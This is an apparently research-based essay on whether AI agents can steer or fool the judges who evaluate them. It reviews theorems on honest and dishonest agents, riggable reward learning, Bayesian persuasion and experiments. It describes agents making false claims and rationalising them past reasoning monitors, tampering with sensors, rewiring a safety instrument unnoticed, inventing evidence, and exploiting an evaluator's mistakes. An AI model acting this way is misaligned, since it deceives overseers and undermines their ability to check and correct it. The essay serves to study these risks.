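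When a plan fools the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that this again gives the AI an incentive to tamper with the sensors, which is a way of influencing the judge beforehand. More cameras might help, but the researchers did not want to depend on them because a better planner might defeat those too. They also considered favouring the direct translator during training, for example by penalising reporters that were complex or slow to compute. For each penalty, they could describe circumstances in which training might still favour the human simulator.

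### What the 2026 theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues put this problem into mathematical form. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs showing how facts, decisions and rewards affect one another. Let *Y* be the fact in question, such as whether a pipe is sound or cracked, and let *D* be the agent's answer. The answer is truthful if *D* = *Y*. It is honest if it is the value that the agent considers most probable:

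Pr_A(*Y* = *D* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes), for every possible value *y*.

Here Pr_A means probability according to the agent's own model of the world. Under this definition, the agent must give its best guess but need not state its confidence. An agent that thinks the pipe is 51% likely to be sound is therefore honest when it says "sound".

Friedl and colleagues use football referees to show how an honest decision can be wrong. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, so some of his honest decisions are wrong. Another has linesmen who are always right, but he believes someone has bribed them. When he overrules a correct call, he is also honest but wrong, because his model of the world is mistaken.

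Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions under which honest and truthful answers coincide. First, the agent's observations must leave only one possible value of *Y*. Second, the agent must be capable enough, meaning that its reward stays within a certain distance of the best achievable, however the environment changes. The proof relies on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's earlier result that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under all such changes must have a nearly accurate model of its environment. As the agent's reward approaches the best achievable, the probability it assigns to the true value of *Y* approaches 1. Once that probability passes one half, the agent's best guess is correct.

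The theorem suggests that rewarding true answers might also produce honest ones, but its first condition is hard to meet. It isn't met when a pipe with no sensor cracks, or when linesmen are right only 99% of the time.

Developers also need someone to decide which answers to reward, so Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, who rewards the agent when its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. The evaluator makes a "learnable mistake" when, given what the agent observes, the answer most likely to be true differs from the answer the evaluator is most likely to give. An agent is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest expected reward available in every training situation. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent is an evaluation simulator, the more general form of the human simulator.

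Suppose the inspector takes fresh paint as a sign of good maintenance. The agent examines a painted pipe and concludes that it is 90% likely to be cracked, but that the inspector is 95% likely to call it sound. Answering "sound" earns the reward 95% of the time and answering "cracked" only 5%, so an agent that maximises its reward will say "sound". Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the inspector misreads one pipe in ten for no discernible reason, an agent that knows a pipe is cracked still does best to say so.

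Theorem 5.2 is the result mentioned earlier, that even correct feedback does not guarantee an honest agent. It assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and a training process that does not favour one agent over another if both perform equally well in training. The proof compares two goals, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the evaluator's answer. These goals lead to different behaviour only when the evaluator makes mistakes. That never happens in training, so success there cannot show which goal the agent has acquired.

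Theorem 5.2 shows that a risk exists, but not how large it is. Real training methods might happen to favour honest agents, and developers might avoid the assumption of indifference by examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues recommend research on this but offer no solution. They also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, though they acknowledge that an advanced AI might not.

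### From predicting a judge to changing one

The theorems concern an agent that predicts its judge. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 hold for almost all environments where there is a single decision and a single reward, the best decision depends on the state of the world, and the decision doesn't affect anything else the reward depends on. These conditions exclude prior influence, because the agent takes no action before its answer and the answer cannot affect the evaluator. The proof of Theorem 5.2 doesn't need these conditions, but it too treats the evaluator's verdict as something the agent can match but not alter.

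An evaluation simulator that can also act before the verdict can gain by influencing the judge. Suppose the agent earns 1 for matching the inspector's opinion and nothing otherwise, and she is 60% likely to decide that the plant is safe. If it answers "safe", its expected reward is 0.6. If a favourable selection of reports makes her 95% likely to decide that the plant is safe, its expected reward rises to 0.95. The agent gains even if it does not care whether the plant runs, because a more predictable judge is easier to match. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar danger: a question-answering system whose answers affect the world may learn to give answers that make later events easier to predict. An agent that also wants the restart has a reason to push the inspector towards one particular verdict.

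An evaluation simulator also makes truthfulness amplification useless where it matters most. If its influence has worked, the inspector doesn't believe she has been misled, so when she asks whether she has, the simulator says no.

Solving the problem of latent knowledge would therefore help a good deal. With a direct translator, the inspector would learn that two reports were missing, just as the owner of the SmartVault would learn about the camera. But Christiano and colleagues deliberately excluded subtle changes to the human from the problem. They imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips in the world. Five years later, he decides to devote his life to making paperclips, and when he looks back over his reasoning, he finds nothing wrong with it.

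Even an AI that reported its latent knowledge in the way Christiano and colleagues hope for would not warn the man about the advertisement's effect on him. They want the AI to answer questions about events that people can understand, and he doesn't understand how the advertisement affected him. To him, its effect looks the same as random chance. They suggest considering all the versions of himself who might have watched other advertisements instead. Almost all of them would think the paperclip plan a bad idea, which would make the one exception suspicious. They call this their best guess and expect many complications. Without something like it, honest answers could protect the inspector from a selective file but not from a gradual change in her standards.

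### Agents that argue away their own doubts

Even if developers could make an agent assert only what it believes, the agent might change its belief before it speaks. Something close to this happened in a recent experiment. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which AI agents handle their employees' messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. Four employees let their agents divide up two projects. Bob has to work on the first and Dan on the second, and each needs one of the two data scientists, Alice and Carol. Private messages reveal that both women refuse to work with Bob because he has repeatedly harassed them. The messages also show that they are poorly prepared for Dan's project. In one, Alice calls herself "substantially underprepared" and predicts that she would fail to deliver the work in two weeks.

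The agents are instructed not to reveal anything their employees have shared in private. When someone refuses a project, Dan's agent is instructed to press them for the actual obstacle. An agent that wants to keep its employee away from Bob can invent a reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or give in, and nobody tells it to deceive.

Taraz and colleagues ran the simulation ten times with each of seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, 135 tried to get Dan's project. Of those 135, 41 made false claims, for example that their employee was well suited to the work, and 66 presented a true but secondary consideration as the real reason. The other 28 deceived no one, mostly because they declined to explain.

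These models write out their reasoning before they act, so the researchers could check it for signs of doubt. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. In 18 of these 20, the agent then argued the doubt away before sending the message, and in 12 of the 18 it came to treat the false claim as true. In one run, Carol's agent noted that calling her "strong for T2", the label for Dan's project, would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that this was "not a lie". Other agents redefined a word or described the claim as a more positive way of putting the same facts. Some dropped the disputed claim, checked a different statement that was true, and declared that one honest.

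The other 21 agents that made false claims expressed no such doubt, although each had read the message that contradicted its claim. In their reasoning, 86 agents recognised a false claim or a substitute reason, but only 9 of them still described it that way when they sent the message.

Taraz and colleagues tested an honesty rule in a version of the simulation with a stricter confidentiality instruction. Using five models, they compared 100 agents that were told never to lie on their employee's behalf with 100 that were not. The rule did not reduce deception. Agents made 28 false claims in one condition and 30 in the other, and gave 34 and 38 misleading substitute reasons. But with the rule, false claims made without first acknowledging that they were false rose from 9 to 16. The researchers call this a small effect, and think the rule may have led agents to skip doubting their claims instead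 of making them more honest.

This suggests that an agent can satisfy a rule about its own beliefs much as it can satisfy a rule about the judge's. The rule applies when the agent speaks, and by then earlier reasoning has removed the belief that would have made the statement dishonest. According to the researchers, a monitor that searched the reasoning for a plan to deceive would miss most of what they observed, because the agent has usually stopped describing its message as deceptive by the time it posts it.

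The experiment is weaker evidence about what the agents believed than about what they did. Written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produces a model's answer, and Taraz and colleagues make no claims about what the agents intended. Another language model classified each agent's reasoning three times, and the majority result was used. All three classifications agreed for 70 of the 86 agents. The experiment also used only one scenario, in which the agents had a good motive for secrecy and no option that satisfied every demand. Agents built on two models whose full reasoning is not public made false claims less often, with 4 of 20 doing so on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 2 of 20 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

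There is also reason to think capable agents won't deceive themselves about everything. An agent that convinced itself a cracked pipe was sound would run the plant badly, and Theorem 4.1 depends on an agent needing an accurate model of the world to perform well. But the agents in the simulation rarely had to get a physical fact wrong. They mostly had to accept a generous reading of a phrase such as "strong for", which didn't hurt their performance.

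All 41 false claims would violate a rule against negligent falsehoods, whatever the agents had come to believe, because each agent had read the evidence against its own claim. The researchers identified the claims by comparing the agents' messages with the company's records, and this comparison was reliable because they had written the records.

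## Under what conditions can an agent steer the standard it is held to?

If the judge's verdict is already fixed, an agent can choose when to learn it but can't change it. If the agent can decide the verdict itself, the verdict doesn't constrain it at all. Armstrong and colleagues, who gave the example of the child choosing a career, worked out the mathematics of the cases in between. They study an agent that learns its goal from people while already pursuing that goal, so it can act to get particular answers from them.

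### Asking the mother or the father

An environment, *μ*, is one way the world might be. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a prior, which gives each one a starting probability. A history, *h*, is the complete record of what the agent did and observed. For each history, a learning process gives the probability that a goal *R* is the right one, P(*R* | *h*).

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on the environment. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

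P(*R* | *h*) = the sum, over every *μ*, of P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*)

A process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the goal it can expect to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, and riggable otherwise. With two possible goals, this means no choice of actions makes either one more likely. The condition must hold at every point, including after the agent has learned something. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still influence some unriggable processes.

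The child shows the difference. One parent's answer settles the matter, and the child picks which parent to ask. Only the child's beliefs about the parents change from row to row:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
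| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

When the parents agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact that already holds. When they answer independently, the mother may say "banker" and the father "doctor". The right career then depends on which parent the child asks, not on any fact about the world. But the child can't tell in advance which career its choice of parent will make right, so it can't use that choice to favour banking.

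### Choosing an expert

The same definitions apply to verdicts on a statement. Suppose the rule at the chemical plant is that the agent may consult either a metallurgist or a process engineer, and the first answer is final. If the two experts always agree, the agent can learn the verdict but not influence it. If each expert is as likely to approve as to refuse, and the agent knows nothing more, its chance of approval is 50% whichever one it consults. If it knows that the metallurgist will approve and the engineer will refuse, it can choose the verdict by choosing whom to consult.

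The agent doesn't need to be certain how each expert will rule. If past rulings suggest that the metallurgist approves 70% of such plants and the engineer 40%, choosing the metallurgist over the engineer raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points. Whether a process is riggable therefore depends on what the agent knows as well as on the rule. A regulator might correctly find that today's agent can't rig a procedure, but a later agent that had read both experts' old reports could rig the same procedure. Drawing the expert by lot would remove this advantage, though the agent could still try to influence both experts beforehand.

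A verdict that the agent cannot influence can still be wrong, because both experts may miss the same crack. The agent may then learn to reproduce their mistakes, as in the theorems of Friedl and colleagues.

### Equal odds can hide a reversal

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how an agent can manipulate an unriggable process. A coin toss decides which colour the agent will play. Normally its goal is for its own colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it is rewarded for a white win when it plays black and for a black win when it plays white. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and plays to lose.

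An agent could similarly manipulate a safety instrument. Suppose half of all plants are safe, and a plant may restart only if the instrument shows "safe". Before anyone takes a reading, the agent can reverse the wiring so that only the unsafe plants pass. Half the plants pass either way, so an auditor who watched only the approval rate would notice nothing. If a restart is worth 10 to the agent at a safe plant and 12 at an unsafe one, which runs hotter, the agent expects 6 from reversing the wires and 5 from leaving them alone.

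Theorem 4 of Armstrong and colleagues shows that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable substitute with the same expected goal after every history, provided that the set of possible environments can be enlarged. An agent would behave the same way under either process, but the substitute can be very odd. For the child with independent parents, one version sets the goal to one and a half times the banker's goal minus half the doctor's when both parents would answer "banker", and to half of each when they disagree. If we score a verdict as 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, the same construction gives 1.5 when both experts would approve and −0.5 when both would refuse, numbers that average out correctly but that no expert could give as a verdict.

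Unriggability does ensure that the best plan never sacrifices reward with certainty, meaning that no other plan is guaranteed to do better under every goal the agent might end up with. In a riggable process, the best plan can make this sacrifice. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either goal. The child still asks her, because her answer makes banker the goal, and a banker's 10 points minus 1 is more than a doctor's 1. Similarly, the plant's agent might pay to fly in a sympathetic metallurgist, although the trip improves neither the plant nor the evidence.

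A process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its goals makes the agent's best plan wasteful in this way (Theorem 7). The relabelling must preserve mixtures, so that a half-and-half mixture of two goals becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. A riggable process may therefore seem to work well because of the particular rewards at stake, and the waste can appear if those rewards change.

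### The letter someone would have written

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to pursue whatever goal someone puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that goal itself. If we instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope if we had never switched it on, it can still write a message, but it learns nothing from that message about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

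The general method starts with a default policy *π*, a fixed way of behaving such as doing nothing. For each environment, we work out what the original process would have concluded if the agent had followed the default:

P(*R* | *μ*) = the sum, over every *h*, of P(*h* | *π*, *μ*) × P(*R* | *h*)

The agent's actual behaviour doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the agent can't affect the result.

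To compare the two designs, Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money lies to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope lies to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. A standard agent takes its goal from whichever parent it reaches first. A counterfactual agent has the default policy of walking to its mother, so its goal is whatever she would say, even if it goes elsewhere. The researchers treated her answer as correct and scored both agents by it:

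| What the parents say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent | What the standard agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | Walks to its mother to hear an answer it already knows, then collects the money |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | −0.1 | Takes the money without asking anyone |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 2.45 | Asks its father because he is closer |

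In the first row, both agents collect the money, but the standard agent takes four extra steps. It can't act on what it knows its mother would say, because only an answer she has given counts.

The second row is more worrying. Until the standard agent asks, its goal is an even mixture of banking and medicine, and under that mixture the money is worth 5. If it asked, it would have to become a doctor and earn at most 1. It therefore avoids asking and credits itself with 4.9, although by the answer its mother would have given, it has earned nothing and lost 0.1 for the step. A plant manager might similarly avoid formally asking the inspector a safety question.

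In the third row, the standard agent expects to score 5.2, slightly more than the counterfactual agent, because the walk to its father is shorter. But half the time its mother would have disagreed with him, so its actual score averages 2.45. When the researchers told the agents that the parents always agreed, both asked the father and scored 5.2.

The counterfactual agent's advantage comes partly from the scoring, because the researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. They also supplied the probabilities of each parent's answers, but nobody can look up what an inspector would have said if an agent had never existed. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This conflicts with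 the suggestion by Evans and colleagues that evaluators treat many rulings as provisional, because an agent can get people to revise those rulings in its favor.

### A judge who reasons perfectly

The child in these examples accepts an answer without considering why someone chose to ask that parent. A fully rational judge would consider that reason. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies whether anyone can still steer such a judge.

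In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and the law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation. But he decides what to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and whom to question. The judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation and that he wants her to convict.

Suppose the inspector at the plant again gives the statement "this plant is safe to run" a probability of 0.3, and for now that she signs if it reaches 0.5. The agent chooses a pressure test and must report the result truthfully. If it runs no test, she never signs, and if it runs a perfect test, she signs only for the 30 plants in every 100 that are safe. The agent does best with a test gentle enough that all the safe plants and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones pass. Out of 100 plants, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones then pass. The inspector works out that a plant that has passed is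 50% likely to be safe, so she signs for all 60, although she knows that only 30 are safe.

With the stricter threshold of 0.8, the agent needs a tougher test, which only 3 in 28 unsafe plants pass. Out of 100 plants, 30 safe ones and 7.5 unsafe ones pass on average:

| Test | Plants she signs for | False statements among those she accepts | Her average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none accepted | 0.30 |
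| Perfect | 30% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Agent's best, threshold 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Agent's best, threshold 0.8 | 37.5% | 20% | 0.30 |

The agent says nothing false and hides no result. It needn't even know whether a particular plant is safe when it chooses the pressure.

The last column is constant because a rational person can't expect evidence to move her belief in a particular direction. If she did, she should already have moved it. With the threshold at 0.8, she ends up at 0.8 for 37.5% of plants and at 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.30. Because this average is fixed, the agent gets the most signatures with tests that leave her only just willing to sign when she signs and certain that the plant is unsafe when she refuses. For any threshold *t* above 0.3, the highest possible rate of acceptance is therefore 0.3/*t*.

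In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the inspector's belief is unriggable, because its expected value is the same whichever test the agent runs. Her verdict is riggable, because the test raises the chance of a signature from 0 to 37.5%. They differ because her belief can change by degrees, while a signature is all or nothing. She signs only if her belief reaches 0.8, so the agent gets no more from a belief of 0.79 than from 0, and gains nothing by raising it past 0.8.

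Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general way to find the agent's best result from a graph of its payoff against the judge's belief. If a string is stretched tightly over the top of the graph, its height above the judge's starting belief is the most the agent can achieve. When the payoff is a signature, the graph is a step, and the string runs straight from zero up to the edge of the step.

The inspector could also reduce this incentive by setting the plant's permitted output in proportion to her confidence. The string would then lie flat along the graph, and the agent would gain nothing from any test. If output rose faster than her confidence, the agent would do best by revealing everything. Suppose she permits a fraction of full output equal to the square of her probability. The plant then runs at 0.09 of full output with no test, and averages 0.24 with the agent's previous best test and 0.30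 with a perfect test. Many decisions can't be graded like this, though. For example, a plant with a cracked pipe may be dangerous at any output.

### What a rational judge gains, and what she must know

Rationality does protect the inspector. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication with a rational judge would gain their prosecutor more, so 37.5% is a ceiling. An agent couldn't exceed it by suppressing results or by talking more. At most 20% of the statements she accepts will be false, compared with 70% when she took two selected reports at face value.

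But the agent's best test also leaves her exactly as well off as if the agent had told her nothing. A threshold of 0.8 means that she considers signing for an unsafe plant four times as bad as refusing a safe one. If she never signs, she refuses 30 safe plants in every 100. With the agent's test, she refuses no safe plants but signs for 7.5 unsafe ones, which is as bad as refusing 30 safe ones.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this to many questions at once. A person tries to answer a series of yes-or-no questions correctly, while an AI that can see the answers tries to get the person to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the person gains nothing from the AI's best strategy. For example, if there are ten such questions and each has a 30% chance of the answer being "yes", the person would average seven correct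 answers by always guessing "no", and would still average seven by using the AI's advice.

If the questions are related, a message about one can reveal something about another, so the person may score higher. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the score can rise at most halfway from the person's score alone to a perfect score, which in this example means 8.5. Since guessing alone gets at least half the answers right, the improvement can never exceed 50%. They found a case with six related questions in which it is about 26%. These results limit how much a person can learn from a single AI with its own agenda, but don't guarantee that the person will learn anything.

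According to *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a person who consults several AIs with different faults can do about as well as with a perfectly aligned one, if some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to the person's own. An agent that always wants a restart and a rival that always wants a closure don't meet this condition, because no mixture of their goals depends on whether the plant is safe. Competition between them might still help the inspector, but the paper's theorem doesn't guarantee it.

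All these results assume that the judge understands how the agent chooses what to tell her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves something similar for longer interactions. If a person knows an AI assistant's policy (its complete rule for choosing actions), she can keep her beliefs calibrated, so that events she considers 80% likely happen 80% of the time, even when the assistant interferes with what she sees. The interference leaves her less certain but doesn't mislead her. If the assistant learns between rounds, she also has to know how its policy changes. A well-calibrated estimate of the policy is enough, but an inspector is unlikely to have even that for a large neural network.

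Emmons and colleagues also found that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may have good reasons to withhold observations. It may do so to signal something it can't say directly, or to simplify a choice for someone who makes more mistakes when given all the details. A rule against withholding anything would therefore prevent some help as well as some manipulation.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that both sides start with the same beliefs. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) examines the case in which they don't. Suppose the inspector gives the plant a 0.3 probability of being safe, but the agent has good reason to put it at 0.6. With the same test as before, the agent expects the plant to pass 64% of the time and the inspector's belief to average 0.51. Her belief is therefore unriggable when judged by her own probabilities, but not when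 judged by the agent's. In this case the agent would be moving her towards the truth, but an agent with better information can also foresee which tests will mislead her.

An agent that doesn't know the judge's starting belief can learn about it from her record. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the judge convicts 40% of defendants. If she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, the averaging rule puts the share of defendants who are guilty between 20% and about 70%. The share is 20% if she thought guilt and innocence equally likely whenever she convicted and was certain of innocence whenever she acquitted. It is about 70% if she was certain of guilt whenever she convicted and put the chance of guilt just below 0.5 whenever she acquitted.

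Keeping the threshold secret gives the judge only modest protection. Robertson modelled a judge who weighs the loss from a wrongful conviction more heavily than the gain from a just verdict. The prosecutor can benefit from persuasion even when this aversion is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it. The plant example shows why. The agent's best test raises the inspector's confidence exactly to her threshold, so if the agent aims for 0.80 and she requires 0.85, she never signs. But if the agent aims for 0.85 to be safe, she still signs 35% of the time.

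The assumption that the agent reports results truthfully is the one most likely to fail under training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and the reward depended almost entirely on how far the prosecutor moved a juror, played by another model, towards conviction. Against a juror that was hard to persuade, the prosecutors invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards.

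That juror began with a belief of 0.1 in the defendant's guilt, and the trained prosecutors raised it by 0.86 on average. If 0.1 had been well founded and the juror had reasoned perfectly, its average belief would have stayed at 0.1. The researchers simply assigned the starting value, so the shift doesn't measure how badly the juror reasoned, but it does show that the limits on persuading a rational judge did not protect this juror.

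### When it pays to change the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor can't change what the judge cares about. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when an AI can change what a person cares about. They describe a person by a cognitive state, which includes beliefs, preferences, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions. Those actions can change this state as well as the rest of the world. The cognitive state corresponds to the inspector's state *h* in the two-step model.

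Carroll and colleagues count an AI as influencing a person if the person's way of evaluating things is likely to develop differently than it would have under an inactive policy, in which the AI does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

In the paper's main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, and he values the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at 100. If the AI adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them, the exposures total −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. Over three or more steps, the AI therefore scores highest by converting him and keeping him converted.

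Theorem 1 generalises this for a person who can be in one of two states and never returns from the second to the first. If the best long-run average reward in the second state is higher than any the AI could earn by leaving the person alone, then over a long enough period the AI earns more by causing the change, because the gain continues after a one-time loss. Suppose that loosening the inspector's standards loses an agent 20 units of reward once, then earns it 5 extra units every month. An agent that plans four months ahead breaks even, and one that plans a year ahead gains 40. Shortening the planning period doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. Clickbait attracts attention immediately and reduces trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

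The theorem shows when influence pays if the AI serves people as they are at each moment. Carroll and colleagues compared this objective with seven others, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
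| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early views, and can still lead to influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he or she would have become without the AI | Can still lead to influence, and gives up on helping the person improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Allows influence that pays immediately, and limits what the AI can do |
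| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still lead to influence |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

The weakness of initial reward is the least obvious, because an AI that answers only to a person's original wishes seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him, and he becomes a poet who hates being one. At the plant, judging every statement by the inspector's first-day standards would stop the agent from benefiting by loosening them, but it would also prevent her from using anything she had since learned about reading ultrasound scans.

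ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows an AI to influence someone only if every possible version of that person would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. This rules out converting Bob, because his original self objects. But it also blocks any change that even one possible version of the person would regret, including very unreasonable versions, such as the conspiracy theorist a person might become. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

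They also found that the mathematics alone isn't always enough to distinguish good influence from bad. With the same states and numbers, a different story can make the AI's influence on Bob seem welcome. Comparing the influence with inaction doesn't settle this either, because telling the inspector about a cracked pipe also changes how she evaluates the plant. If she normally relies on the agent for her sensor readings, it isn't clear what inaction would mean, since she would also change her beliefs if the agent stopped sending them.

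Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the idea that people have settled preferences that an AI could leave alone. They draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that people form preferences partly through their dealings with other people and with technology, and that even asking about a preference can shape it. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers mean the same thing. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers treat alignment as governing how an AI changes people over time, so that, among other things, people endorse the changes on reflection. They offer this as a research programme, and someone would still have to judge whether that endorsement was itself the result of manipulation.

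Their argument also makes it harder to define a standard that the agent can't influence. Such a standard needs a fact about what the judge would say that doesn't depend on anything the agent does. If her answer depends on the wording of the question, that fact exists only once the wording is fixed, and at the plant the agent may draft the inspection form.

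## Have AI systems been observed influencing those who judge them?

Experiments are needed to show whether AI systems influence their judges, because the theory only shows when an agent would gain by doing so. Most of the relevant experiments test something slightly different, so it helps to group them by what happens to the judge.

Prior influence requires an earlier action that changes the judge, or the way the judging works, so that a later statement passes. A system can also mislead a judge without changing her beforehand. Sometimes the statement itself does this, as when the plant's agent writes such a polished report that the inspector overlooks the error in it. Sometimes the system has learned a weakness that the judge already had, such as a habit of taking fresh paint for good maintenance, and chooses statements that exploit it.

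Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on misleading statements and learned weaknesses, but much less on AI systems influencing their judges beforehand. One simulated setting comes close to this, and studies of persuasion and trust test parts of the process separately.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more convincing without making them more correct. They trained small language models on two tasks: answering a question about a long passage and arguing for the answer, and writing a program. They had people check outputs from before and after the training.

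Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, far too little to read a passage of several thousand words in full. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on verdicts about this kind of question and the other on chatbot users' general preferences.

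| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The students checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they were not putting in less effort. But its programs were harder to read, so they had to rely on those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and had an error that was easier to find. On the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible statistics and defended wrong answers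 more consistently.

Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received no passage. Under these conditions, a model can only guess and then argue well for its guess. When they reran the training, the models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

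They then repeated the training for the general reward model with whole passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They lacked the computing budget to test every change separately. They also did not repeat the human study, the specialised reward model or the programming task, although they found that the cuts had also affected about a third of the programming problems.

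Chandna and colleagues say Wen's team defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, but think most developers would call it a bug. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how often ordinary training produces misleading behaviour.

The corrected experiment suggests that models have less reason to mislead when both they and the reward model can see the evidence, because being right then earns more reward. A developer can usually give both of them the evidence during training. At the plant, however, the agent may decide how much of the file the inspector receives, and therefore how much being right will help it.

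*Gaming the Judge*, a 2026 study, found that an agent's description of its own work can sway AI judges too, although the researchers themselves rewrote the descriptions.

### Learning where the judge goes wrong

In a 2023 project called *Tall Tales*, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues built a judge with a known weakness. They trained one model to mark answers to questions about short passages, but reversed the labels on every question about fruit. The judge therefore accepted false answers about fruit and true answers about everything else. The researchers then trained other models to give answers this judge would accept.

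The models learned to do so. Given a passage stating that apples are low in potassium, one trained version of GPT-3.5 answered that they are high in it. When the researchers changed the passage to say the opposite, the model reversed its answer and was wrong again. This suggests that it had read the passage correctly and was contradicting it. The evidence about whether the model believed its false answers is anecdotal, though, and in some other tests it behaved as if it did.

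Larger models learned the pattern from fewer examples of the judge's mistakes. GPT-3.5 satisfied the judge about equally well whether fruit questions made up 25%, 50% or 75% of its training, while a much smaller model did far better at 75% than at 25%. When every training question was about fruit, the models also gave false answers on other subjects, and the judge rejected them. A model therefore needs examples of the judge being right as well as wrong to exploit the weakness without being caught on other subjects.

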